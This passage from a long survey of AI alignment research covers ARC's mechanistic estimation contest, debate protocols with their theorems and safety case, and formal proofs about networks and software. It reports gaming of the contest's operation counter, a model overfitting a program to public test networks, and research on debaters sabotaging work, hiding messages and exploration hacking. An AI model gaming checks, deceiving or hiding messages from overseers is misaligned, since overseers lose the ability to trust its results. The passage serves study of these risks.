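The experiments did use ReLU. At width 256 and equal compute, the error was around 1,000 times smaller than with sampling in networks with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with 4. With 8 hidden layers, the fourth-order version was less accurate than sampling.

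The results on rare events are closer to ARC's purpose. The team changed a network with 4 hidden layers so that a final neuron outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. Using as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples, the third-order method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. Drawing that many samples gives a worse estimate than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695.

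These networks are still random and untrained. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to copy another one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random weights.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened a contest to improve these methods. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average output of each neuron in the last layer. A grader compares the answers with reference values from about a billion runs of each network. The score is

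mean squared error × max(0.1, compute used ÷ compute budget),

and lower is better. (AIcrowd first announced 0.5 in place of 0.1.) If a program exceeds the budget on some network, the grader replaces its answers for that network with zeros.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Arithmetic operations allowed per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
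| Prizes | none | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In every phase, the budget is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The first two columns come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Phase 2 closed on 17 October.

Most of the prize money depends only on the score, and contestants may use any method, including sampling. ARC also awards a smaller prize in each phase at its own discretion, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and opaque AI-written code. The contest needs both kinds of prize because the grader can measure accuracy and compute but not whether a method is mechanistic.

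ARC encouraged contestants to use language models as much as they liked, partly to find out how far AI can get on ARC's problems when there is a clear number to improve. It also warned that the program that counts operations is "definitely hackable", for example by changing the counts held in memory, and made contestants responsible for ensuring that their entries didn't hack it.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the entries, describes a bug in the counter that left out the additions in some calculations and so roughly doubled the budget. The contestant who reported the bug disclosed that it invalidated one of their own high-ranking entries. When AIcrowd rescored the public leaderboard, two entries disappeared from the top. Their scores had been better than any published technique could explain, and nobody has said publicly how they worked. In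 another case, GPT-5.5 fitted a contestant's program to the public test networks, and an audit by a second AI model found the overfitting. Such overfitting wouldn't win a prize, since the final ranking uses new networks.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all computation outside the counter. The counter shows a general difficulty with scored targets. The networks and the error formula are precise, but the score also depends on thousands of lines of ordinary software that contestants have a reason to exploit.

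### Whether mechanistic methods beat sampling

They lost in Phase 1, where the strongest published entries ran the network on carefully chosen inputs. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without constant terms doubles its output, so only the input's direction needs to be sampled. Several teams used the same set of 66,048 directions, spread almost perfectly evenly. One contestant, kaileh57, proved that for infinitely wide networks no other fixed set of that size can reduce the error by more than 0.0233%, provided no direction has negative weight. The proof came with files that let others recheck the calculation by computer.

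Cumulant methods worked poorly at 32 layers. According to an earlier version of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, ARC's third-order program improved on a simpler mechanistic method by a factor of 46 at 4 layers but only 1.3 at 32. The fourth-order program ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that the organizers made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. The change worked. In *Everything we tried*, the contestant 504aldo describes a third-order cumulant method that was about 200 times better than sampling but ranked only tenth on the public leaderboard on 10 September.

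| Network | Method | Public score (× 10⁻⁹) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 wide, 32 layers | Plain sampling | 647 |
| | Team Puffi's mechanistic entry | 1,653 |
| | Team Puffi's entry with chosen directions | 91 |
| | Final public leader, ednacob (method unpublished) | 18 |
| 1,024 wide, 16 layers | Sampling | about 1,200 |
| | 504aldo | 5.4 |
| | Leader on 10 September (method unpublished) | about 2.7 |

Whether mechanistic methods beat sampling depends on both the network's width and its depth. In a separate experiment, jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling at equal but fairly small amounts of compute. At width 64, sampling became more accurate before 24 layers, while at width 1,024 the analytic method stayed more accurate to about 48 layers or beyond. The two were about even at width 256 and 32 layers. Phase 1 had a much larger compute budget, which helps sampling because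 its error keeps falling with more runs.

The 504aldo entry estimates fourth-order effects from the covariances by using one fitted number per layer, so it isn't purely mechanistic by ARC's standards. This shortcut roughly halved the error without extra computation, but nobody knows why it works. The fitted numbers come from eight public networks and might not work for other widths or for trained networks.

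AI did much of the work in the contest. Claude wrote all of 504aldo's code, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. Another contestant, who wrote an 82-page report, used billions of tokens of AI output and edited no code by hand. That contestant suspected that so many teams used similar methods because they were asking similar models, so their agreement may not be independent evidence.

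AIcrowd planned to announce the winners on 15 November, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. The public scores for Phase 2 are therefore provisional, and the top-scoring methods are still unknown.

### Winer's five ingredients

A good estimator for random networks is only the first part of ARC's plan. Winer lists five ingredients for aligning a powerful model and acknowledges that some of them are vague.

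The first is a wide range of mechanistic estimators. The matching sampling principle sets a precise target for these estimators on each architecture, except that the word "mechanistic" is not precisely defined. Researchers can check an estimator's accuracy and running time by experiment or proof, and Winer hopes to assign different architectures to academics in different fields.

The second is a way to find structure as training adds it to the weights and turn it into advice for the estimator. ARC can state what the advice should achieve, but it doesn't know what form it should take. Its best guess involves compressing what is special about the network into a short program. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

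One reason for ARC to watch training, instead of studying only the finished network, comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no efficient analysis of the finished network could find its structure, but someone who watched the training might have seen that structure form.

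The third ingredient is a way to handle real data, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. Analyzing the weights cannot show how often people ask for homework help, so someone has to measure it. ARC accepts sampling for this data because nothing has optimized it to deceive the developer, whereas training may have optimized the model to do so.

The problem can be stated precisely in simple cases. Suppose that inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0, and that the model is a single ReLU. Averaging the model's output over T samples gives an expected squared error of about 0.341/T. Using the samples only to estimate the mean of the inputs, and then calculating the average output from that estimate, gives about 0.25/T, which is 27% lower. ARC has no comparable statement for realistic data.

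The fourth ingredient is something to align the model to, which should be a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. Even a function far too slow to use in practice would be enough, but nobody has written one. A major difficulty is distinguishing making the world better from making the user think it is better. Winer considers this ingredient the most neglected part of the plan. An AI system that detects catastrophes could replace the function, but a cleverer model might fool it.

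The fifth, which Winer marks as optional, is mechanistic anomaly detection. It aims to notice when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason, such as by tampering with a sensor. If it worked, it would address both deception and cheating for reward. But Winer says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, so a machine has nothing to check yet.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. ARC recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

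Matolcsi's greatest worry is about facts that a network has merely learned from data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and there is no deeper reason inside the network. An explanation of GPT-2 has to include this as a brute fact. But if it could also include "the model behaves nicely when asked" as a brute fact, it would not protect against deception. Matolcsi didn't see how to allow the first kind of fact while excluding the second. An ARC researcher conceded at the time that no realistic use of the plan could avoid this problem.

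ARC gave a bolder answer in 2026, and now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as a chess program playing a known opponent. It would work out from the program's weights how much losing a queen lowers the chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games. Only facts about outside data can count as brute facts, which are accepted without explanation, and ARC prefers the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but a learner that prefers simple facts wouldn't adopt "This model always behaves nicely," because that is about as complicated as the model itself.

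A second objection is that a program that looks for good explanations might waste its effort. A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. The program might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the part of the model that hides a deception. ARC replied that it no longer needs to decide which facts are worth explaining. It hopes for one explanation, about as large as the network, that helps answer typical questions about the network. The estimator would deal with unimportant details by running for longer.

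Matolcsi also asked how an explanation could cover things outside the model, such as search engines, people or another AI system that the model builds. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and the explanation is that the system is competent and wants the cameras to show the diamond. This explanation fits both a system that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras. ARC would use separate learned models to represent facts about the environment, but admits that it has worked less on this. ARC offers no guarantee about AI systems that other AI systems build.

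ARC's replies make the plan easier to test, because researchers can try it on networks that play board games or run code, without any outside data. But they also make the plan more demanding. It would require explaining everything a chess network has learned, well enough to beat sampling, and no one has come close to doing that with a trained network. ARC acknowledges that its changes move the difficulty to an earlier stage of the plan.

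Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real data, and to answer questions that sampling cannot answer. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its present value, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

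## Debate between AI systems: what the theorems guarantee

Debate uses only what AI systems write, whereas ARC's plan depends on analyzing a network's weights. One system answers a question, another of similar ability attacks the answer, and a person or a weaker AI system decides who won. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training both systems to win, hoping that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

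The judge can decide a debate without understanding the whole answer. Suppose one system writes a large change to a program, and the other objects that a certain function now returns the wrong value. The two systems trace the function line by line until they disagree only about which version of a library the company's servers run. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

### Finding one false step among a million

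Suppose a ledger has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries. System A claims they add up to $5 million, system B disagrees, and the judge has time to check one addition.

1. A states the running total after entry 524,288.
2. B, which has added up the ledger itself, checks this figure. If it is wrong, there is an error in the first half, and the debate continues there. If it is right, the debate moves to the second half.
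3. A states the running total in the middle of the chosen half, and so on.

After 20 rounds, only one entry is left. A has stated the running totals just before and just after it, and the judge checks that addition. If A's final figure is wrong, at least one half contains a false step in every round, and an honest B can find it. If A has been honest throughout, B has no false step to lead the judge to. A ledger with a billion entries takes ten more rounds.

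*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that debate works for any computation. If the computation takes T steps, an honest debater does work roughly proportional to T log T, since it has to run the computation once. Earlier theorems allowed debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have needed exponential time to win.

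The printed rules contain a mistake. B answers 1 if the first half is wrong, but the debate then continues in the second half, so an honest B that followed the rules literally would lead the judge away from the error. Swapping the two cases fixes this, and the proof already assumes the corrected rule.

A faster version of debate allows cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. Debater A writes out all the steps, debater B names a wrong one, and the judge reads only that step and whatever it depends on.

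### Human judgement as an oracle

Unlike adding up a ledger, most tasks that interest alignment researchers require judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore let the computation consult an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions and stands for human judgement. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The program is a list of instructions in English, one of which is to leave out studies with clear flaws in their methods. The oracle is used to judge whether a study has such a flaw.

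In training, the debaters predict how people would answer questions, and only the judge asks actual people, so the number of questions the judge asks measures the human labour. Computer scientists already had ways to verify a long computation with a single prover, but the main theorems behind them do not hold when the computation consults a black box. Adding a competing prover avoids this problem.

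People also disagree, so the oracle's answers are random. Perhaps 75% of raters would call a certain study flawed. The debate then works as follows:

1. At each step, A states the probability of a "yes".
2. A and B each supply a random number without seeing the other's. The two numbers together determine the answer, which is "yes" with the probability that A stated.
3. B can stop the debate at any step and dispute A's probability. The judge then collects many ratings. A wins if its figure is close enough to their average, and otherwise B wins.
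4. If B never objects, the final answer decides the debate.

A small error at every step could still add up to a large one. The theorem therefore requires the computation M to be K-Lipschitz, which means that for any input x and any other oracle O′,

|P(M with O says yes) − P(M with O′ says yes)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question),

where that difference is between the probabilities of a "yes". Suppose that M asks 1,000 questions. If it picks one at random and repeats the answer, K is about 1. If it says yes only when all 1,000 answers are yes, K can be over 600: when the chance of each yes falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance of a final yes falls from 100% to 37%.

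**Theorem.** Let M be a K-Lipschitz computation with T steps that gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time. There is a debate with cross-examination in which:

- if the right answer is yes, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever B does;
- if the right answer is no, A wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest B, whatever A does;
- an honest debater does work proportional to K²T log T, and the judge asks a number of questions proportional to K².

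The dishonest side may have unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate makes the result more reliable, and the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T, but it is very large. For K = 1, the protocol as printed has the judge collect about 20 million ratings on the disputed step, and A loses if its probability differs from their average by more than 1/600. With a sharper standard inequality, the judge would still need about 3.3 million ratings. In the proof, an honest A also predicts human opinion to within 1/1,200, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do, and they leave open what happens if the oracle is wrong on some questions.

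### The Lean proof

Google DeepMind published a Lean proof of this theorem in November 2023, under the title *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*. In simplified notation, it proves:

```lean
theorem honest_alice_wins (hK : Lipschitz K o) (h : 2/3 ≤ Pr (M o = true)) :
    ∀ bob, 3/5 ≤ Pr (debate honestAlice bob judge o = true)

theorem honest_bob_wins (hK : Lipschitz K o) (h : 2/3 ≤ Pr (M o = false)) :
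    ∀ alice, 3/5 ≤ Pr (debate alice honestBob judge o = false)
```

Alice is A and Bob is B. The second 3/5 is the paper's 2/5 seen from Bob's side.

The Lean version differs from the paper in several ways. It measures work only by the number of oracle queries and ignores memory. It assumes a trusted source of random numbers, so Lean hasn't checked that the two debaters can generate them fairly. It requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. Some sampling constants also differ, and the paper advises trusting the ones in Lean. Irving described the paper as "just a baby step" and wrote the proof mainly to learn the new version of Lean.

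The hypotheses `hK` and `h` still need separate justification. For the caffeine review, `hK` is the assumption that small shifts in the raters' opinions wouldn't change the conclusion much. The hypothesis `h` only specifies what the procedure would conclude if people carried it out in full, and Lean can't determine whether that conclusion is true of caffeine. Even so, this theorem assumes much less than Zarncke's toy version, because the judge has to settle only one disputed step.

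### Obfuscated arguments

All of these protocols assume that the debaters can work through every step in a form people could check, which may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own computation can be short while the version people could judge is far too long to write down. The debaters then have to argue about large parts of the longer version that neither has worked through.

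In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

Prime numbers give a clear example. Let x be a 600-digit number that is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A quick test shows both debaters that x isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A nevertheless claims that x is prime and argues as follows:

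1. If x had factors, one would lie between 2 and the square root of x.
2. Divide that range into ten intervals. There is no factor in the first, none in the second, and so on.

B knows that one of the ten claims is false, but would have to factor x to find out which. If B guesses, A divides the chosen interval into ten again. B has to guess right about 300 times in a row to reach the factor, and the probability of that is about 10⁻³⁰⁰. B could check the ledger by adding up the entries itself, but here it would have to try about 10³⁰⁰ possible factors.

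A doesn't know where the error is either, so A can't give it away under questioning.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that B find the error. A, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. B, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. A then picks a subclaim and bets that B's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement settles the bet.

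Suppose A offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. B gives each a 90% chance of being true. If A picks one and bets that 90% is too low, A gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. A's average gain from this obfuscated argument is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If all ten subclaims are true and A knows it, A makes the same bet and gains 0.1 every time.

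B's probabilities must also be consistent. If B thinks the main claim is false but gives each of the ten subclaims a 90% probability and treats them as independent, those probabilities imply a 35% chance that all ten are true (0.9¹⁰), and A can bet against the mismatch. B avoids this by giving the probabilities one at a time. If the first nine subclaims are true, B gives the tenth a probability of 0.

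B can use the same trick against an honest argument. If the conclusion needs all ten subclaims, B can reject it completely while being off by only 0.1 on each. A's gain then shrinks tenfold with every level of the debate. The theorem therefore requires arguments to be ρ-stable, meaning that an error of at most ε in the probability of every subclaim changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε.

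| Conclusion holds if | ρ | ρ⁵, for five levels |
|---|---|---|
| all ten subclaims are true | 10 | 100,000 |
| at least six of the ten are true | 2 | 32 |

The values of ρ are for arguments whose ten subclaims are all true. The last column gives a rough idea of how many debates training needs before it gets a useful signal.

Let d be the number of levels. The theorem has two parts. An honest prover with ρ-stable arguments, who can answer every subclaim, earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover there is an estimator that holds its average earnings to

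(share of questions the prover answers correctly) × 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is as small as one likes. Lying on a fifth of the questions therefore costs the prover about a fifth of its earnings, even if its arguments are obfuscated. If the honest prover's conditions each fail on at most 1% of questions and training gets close enough to equilibrium, the prover answers fewer than 5% wrongly. At such an equilibrium, neither side can gain much by changing its strategy, with the estimator responding to the prover's.

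These guarantees require an estimator whose size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level. This factor is about a billion when q = 10, so q has to stay small.

The exponent in the estimator's size is three times q, so each extra subclaim makes the estimator at least eight times larger. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one by repeated corrections that use the right answers, which nobody has in practice.

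The protocol rejects unstable arguments even if they are correct, which is safe but can make it useless for some questions. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments, since one false step invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong. Its definition of stability limited changes in the conditional probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. That doesn't cover an estimator like B, who is off by only 0.1 on each subclaim overall but drops the tenth from 1 to 0 once the first nine come out true. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version lists them as co-authors. The acknowledgements thank Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete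 understanding of earlier proofs, and a finished Lean proof would have ruled out this mistake.

The first version also obtained stable arguments by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by someone outside the field, examines what happens when the evidence isn't independent. For example, ten studies based on the same faulty dataset may all be wrong together, and the judge can't verify their independence by asking the oracle.

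As of early December 2026, no AI-produced proof about these protocols seems to have appeared, although the corrected theorem would be a natural target.

### When one prover is enough

Debate needs two systems of similar ability, and at least one must be honest. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proves that a single prover is enough in two cases.

In the first, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers, say 1%, are wrong. To get a false result, the prover must falsify more than 1% of the answers, and 500 random checks would miss all the false ones less than 1% of the time. The prover could still cheat by changing which questions the computation asks, because later questions can depend on earlier answers. The protocols therefore make the prover commit to its questions and answers at the start and prove that it worked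 out the questions correctly.

In the second case, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and the judge needs to query it only once. An ordinary database can be converted into this form, but nobody knows how to convert human judgement.

No single-prover method works for every computation. If changing any one of a million unpredictable answers would change the result, the judge has to check them all. Robustness and stability therefore exclude mostly the same arguments, namely those in which every step is essential.

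A debate whose honest opponent is efficient can't in general hide the prover's evidence from the opponent and the judge. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that such a debate can be turned into a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees, so an impossibility result for single provers also applies to it. This limit would matter to a company that wanted to show an auditor that its code was safe without revealing the code.

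### What a safety case needs besides the theorem

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their imagined system does AI research inside a company, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and the danger is that it sabotages the research. The argument rests on four claims:

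| Claim | Proposed support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training has found nearly the best strategies | A proof that efficient ones exist, and signs that training has converged | A system may avoid a winning strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it |
| Good play leads to mostly correct answers | A proof about the protocol, and tests of human judges | Obfuscated or unstable arguments, and systematic human error |
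| Behaviour carries over to deployment | Continued training on the system's actual work | Slow updates could let errors build up |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | A single action may be enough in a high-stakes setting |

Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule out exploration hacking, the difficulty in the first row, and they call it a major gap. Training can also fail without exploration hacking. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, and the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative exchanges. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes the equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will reach it.

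The second claim requires that the protocol give the same answers as an exhaustive debate in which people judge every branch, and that those answers be true. Theorems address only the first requirement. Training averages out judges' random mistakes but not the biases they share. A dishonest system could also use "safe" to mean "passes the tests" in one branch and "can't cause harm" in another, and a judge who sees only one branch wouldn't notice. Cross-examination prevents this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

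*Debate with self play best of n optimization*, a 2026 experiment, gives some evidence about judges. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters and weaker models as judges, on tasks that included programming problems and Lean proofs. Instead of training the debaters, which takes more compute, the researchers generated several candidate arguments and kept the best. With ten candidates, accuracy rose by 20–40%. In some cases the selected arguments fooled the judge, though debates with more turns were more resistant to this. The researchers could measure these effects because a program can check the answers to the tasks, which isn't possible for many questions about alignment.

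The last two claims depend on the setting. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and a convincing fake result would require 50 bad actions. The system would make about ten errors per run, too few to fake a result even if it chose them all to do harm. The plan resets the datacentre after every run so that errors can't accumulate. But if a single action could release a dangerous system, an error rate of 0.1% would be far too high. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument as a whole isn't strong with current techniques.

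A debater can also pursue a hidden aim while giving the right answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study the 2023 protocol, which accepts any probability close enough to the true one. Debater A can therefore shift its probabilities slightly up or down to convey information unrelated to the question. Each probability conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which limits this particular strategy but doesn't guarantee that the debate carries no hidden message.

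## Proofs about small trained networks and about ordinary software

The debate theorems describe idealized players, so a developer who relies on them has to show that a real system behaves like those players. A proof about an existing network or program doesn't need that step. Researchers have used the weights of some tiny networks to prove how accurate those networks are, and the machine code of everyday programs to prove that certain inputs can't crash them. The software proofs have gone much further, partly because programmers already agree on what a crash is.

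### A guaranteed accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is meant to output the largest. The team trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

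There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. That is hopeless for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten words. Gross and colleagues wanted proofs that take much less work than trying everything. Their theorems have the form

(share of inputs the network answers correctly) ≥ b,

and each proof has two parts:

1. A program C reads the network's weights and returns a number.
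2. A mathematical argument shows that this number is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are.

Running C on a particular network then gives b. The argument is short compared with the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much arithmetic C does. If C always returns 0, the proof is valid and very short, but useless. If C runs the network on every input, b is the exact accuracy, but the proof takes about 140 trillion operations.

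A useful proof between these extremes has to exploit how the network works. Gross and colleagues learned how their networks work through mechanistic interpretability, the study of what algorithm a network's weights carry out. The networks give each input number a share of attention and copy the numbers to the output in proportion to their shares. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the input is 20, 20, 20, 21, the 21 gets about 53% of the attention, so the network should output 21. If the other three numbers are 10s, the 21 gets more than 99.99%. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

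This lets C skip most inputs. Because the output is a weighted mixture, two smaller numbers together can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of them could alone. So it is roughly enough to check inputs with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number (which has a special role because the network gives its answer at that position) and one other. There are only about 87,000 such combinations.

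| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation and check even less | 2 million | 70.2% |

The percentages are averages over the 151 networks. The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the shorter proofs guarantee less of that accuracy.

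### Why small errors pile up

Every explanation of these networks is incomplete, because small irregular numbers remain in the weights after a researcher has accounted for the main pattern. An experimenter can set some of these numbers to zero and see that accuracy barely changes, but a proof must hold even if everything it leaves unexplained takes the values that would reduce accuracy the most.

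A made-up example shows how quickly a worst-case bound becomes loose. Suppose the leftover part of a layer is a 64-by-64 table whose entries are all 0.01 or −0.01, in no visible pattern, and that it acts on 64 numbers that are each 1 or −1. Every output is a sum of 64 small terms that mostly cancel, so its typical size is 0.08. A proof that uses only the size of the entries has to allow for no cancellation, which gives a worst case of 0.64, or 8 times the typical size. The ratio grows to 64 after a second layer of the same kind, and to more than 32,000 after five layers.

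The effect is already visible in the one-layer networks, where a direct path from the last number to the output bypasses the attention and contributes almost nothing to the answer. When Gross and colleagues replaced this path with a simpler approximation and bounded the remainder carefully, they could guarantee an accuracy of 63.3%. When they bounded it with only a standard matrix method, the guarantee fell to 0.0003%.

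They call these accumulating errors a key challenge for the whole approach. ARC's estimators avoid this worst-case reasoning, but they don't produce proofs.

### Understanding as two numbers

Compact proofs measure how well we understand a network by two numbers, the length of the proof and the share of the network's true accuracy that the proof guarantees. The second proof in the table guarantees 95% of the true accuracy with about four million times less arithmetic than trying every input. A false explanation can't produce a guarantee that is too high, because the mathematical argument holds for any weights. If the explanation misses something important, the guaranteed accuracy drops.

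*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations of networks, points out that this method can score an explanation no matter how someone found it. An AI system could therefore propose thousands of explanations, and a program could rank them. Most other questions in interpretability lack a test this clear.

The score also depends on the prover's skill with inequalities. One of the team's tricks for bounding sums raised a guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%. The proof needed about the same amount of arithmetic and, by the team's own measure, left about as much of the network unexplained. So a guarantee may be weak because nobody understands the network, or only because nobody has found the right inequality. Strong AI provers should help find such inequalities.

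Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and tested the approach on another 604 networks with inputs of different lengths. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two groups that adopted the method, in 2024 and 2025. But as of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a compact proof for a language model that people use.

The theorems would also be hard to state for such a model. Gross and colleagues say their template covers any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification". For the toy networks, the specification is simply that the output should be the largest of the four numbers.

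### Proofs for 123 software libraries

According to the newsletter *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Gross and Agrawal later launched Theorem, a research lab for AI and programming languages. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented joint work with Theorem, and Gross and Agrawal were co-authors. In that work, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (collections of functions that other programs use).

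The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. For each library, somebody has already written short pieces of test code that pass the fuzzer's input to the library's functions. Claude's proofs covered 239 of these entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without:

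- a crash;
- a memory-safety error, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data;
- a failed assertion, which is a check that the programmer wrote into the code.

Memory-safety errors matter because attackers can use them to take over a computer. If a program reserves 100 bytes for a name and copies in 200, the extra 100 bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to the reserved space, and an attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may be able to make the program run new instructions.

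The statements came from the fuzz tests. A fuzz test checks that the program doesn't crash on one input, and the specification requires this for all inputs under the size limit. The number of such inputs has more than 160 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the conversion of tests into specifications as automatic. People therefore didn't have to write a new specification for every library, although they still depended on one model of the processor and the operating system.

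The proofs total about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or more than 30 lines per instruction. Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification had long been too expensive for almost everyone. According to Anthropic, it used to take years of expert effort, which ruled it out for most real projects.

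Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. Some had gone undetected for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files. Proof attempts are good at finding such bugs because a single input that crashes the program makes the theorem false. The prover gets stuck at the step where the code goes wrong, even if random inputs would almost never reach that code.

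### What the library proofs leave out

The theorems are about a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor. They don't cover multithreaded programs, libraries loaded while a program is running, or faulty hardware. RISC-V is also much less common than x86, the design used in most servers. Compiling the same library for x86 produces different machine code, which needs its own proof, though bugs fixed in the source stay fixed.

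That gap is closing. Also in October 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running under Linux. Because the proof is about machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

The guarantee also applies only to code that the fuzz tests reach, so a test that immediately rejects every input would satisfy the specification without testing anything. A program that never crashes can also pass while being useless, as a decompression library would if it always returned an empty file.

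Claude proved more than this in two cases. It proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's public standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The description might be wrong, so the researchers compared the interpreter with standard Python on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the other 850 or so were known edge cases.

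This comparison was a test of faithfulness, and it was possible only because a trusted version of Python already existed.

### Where specifications come from

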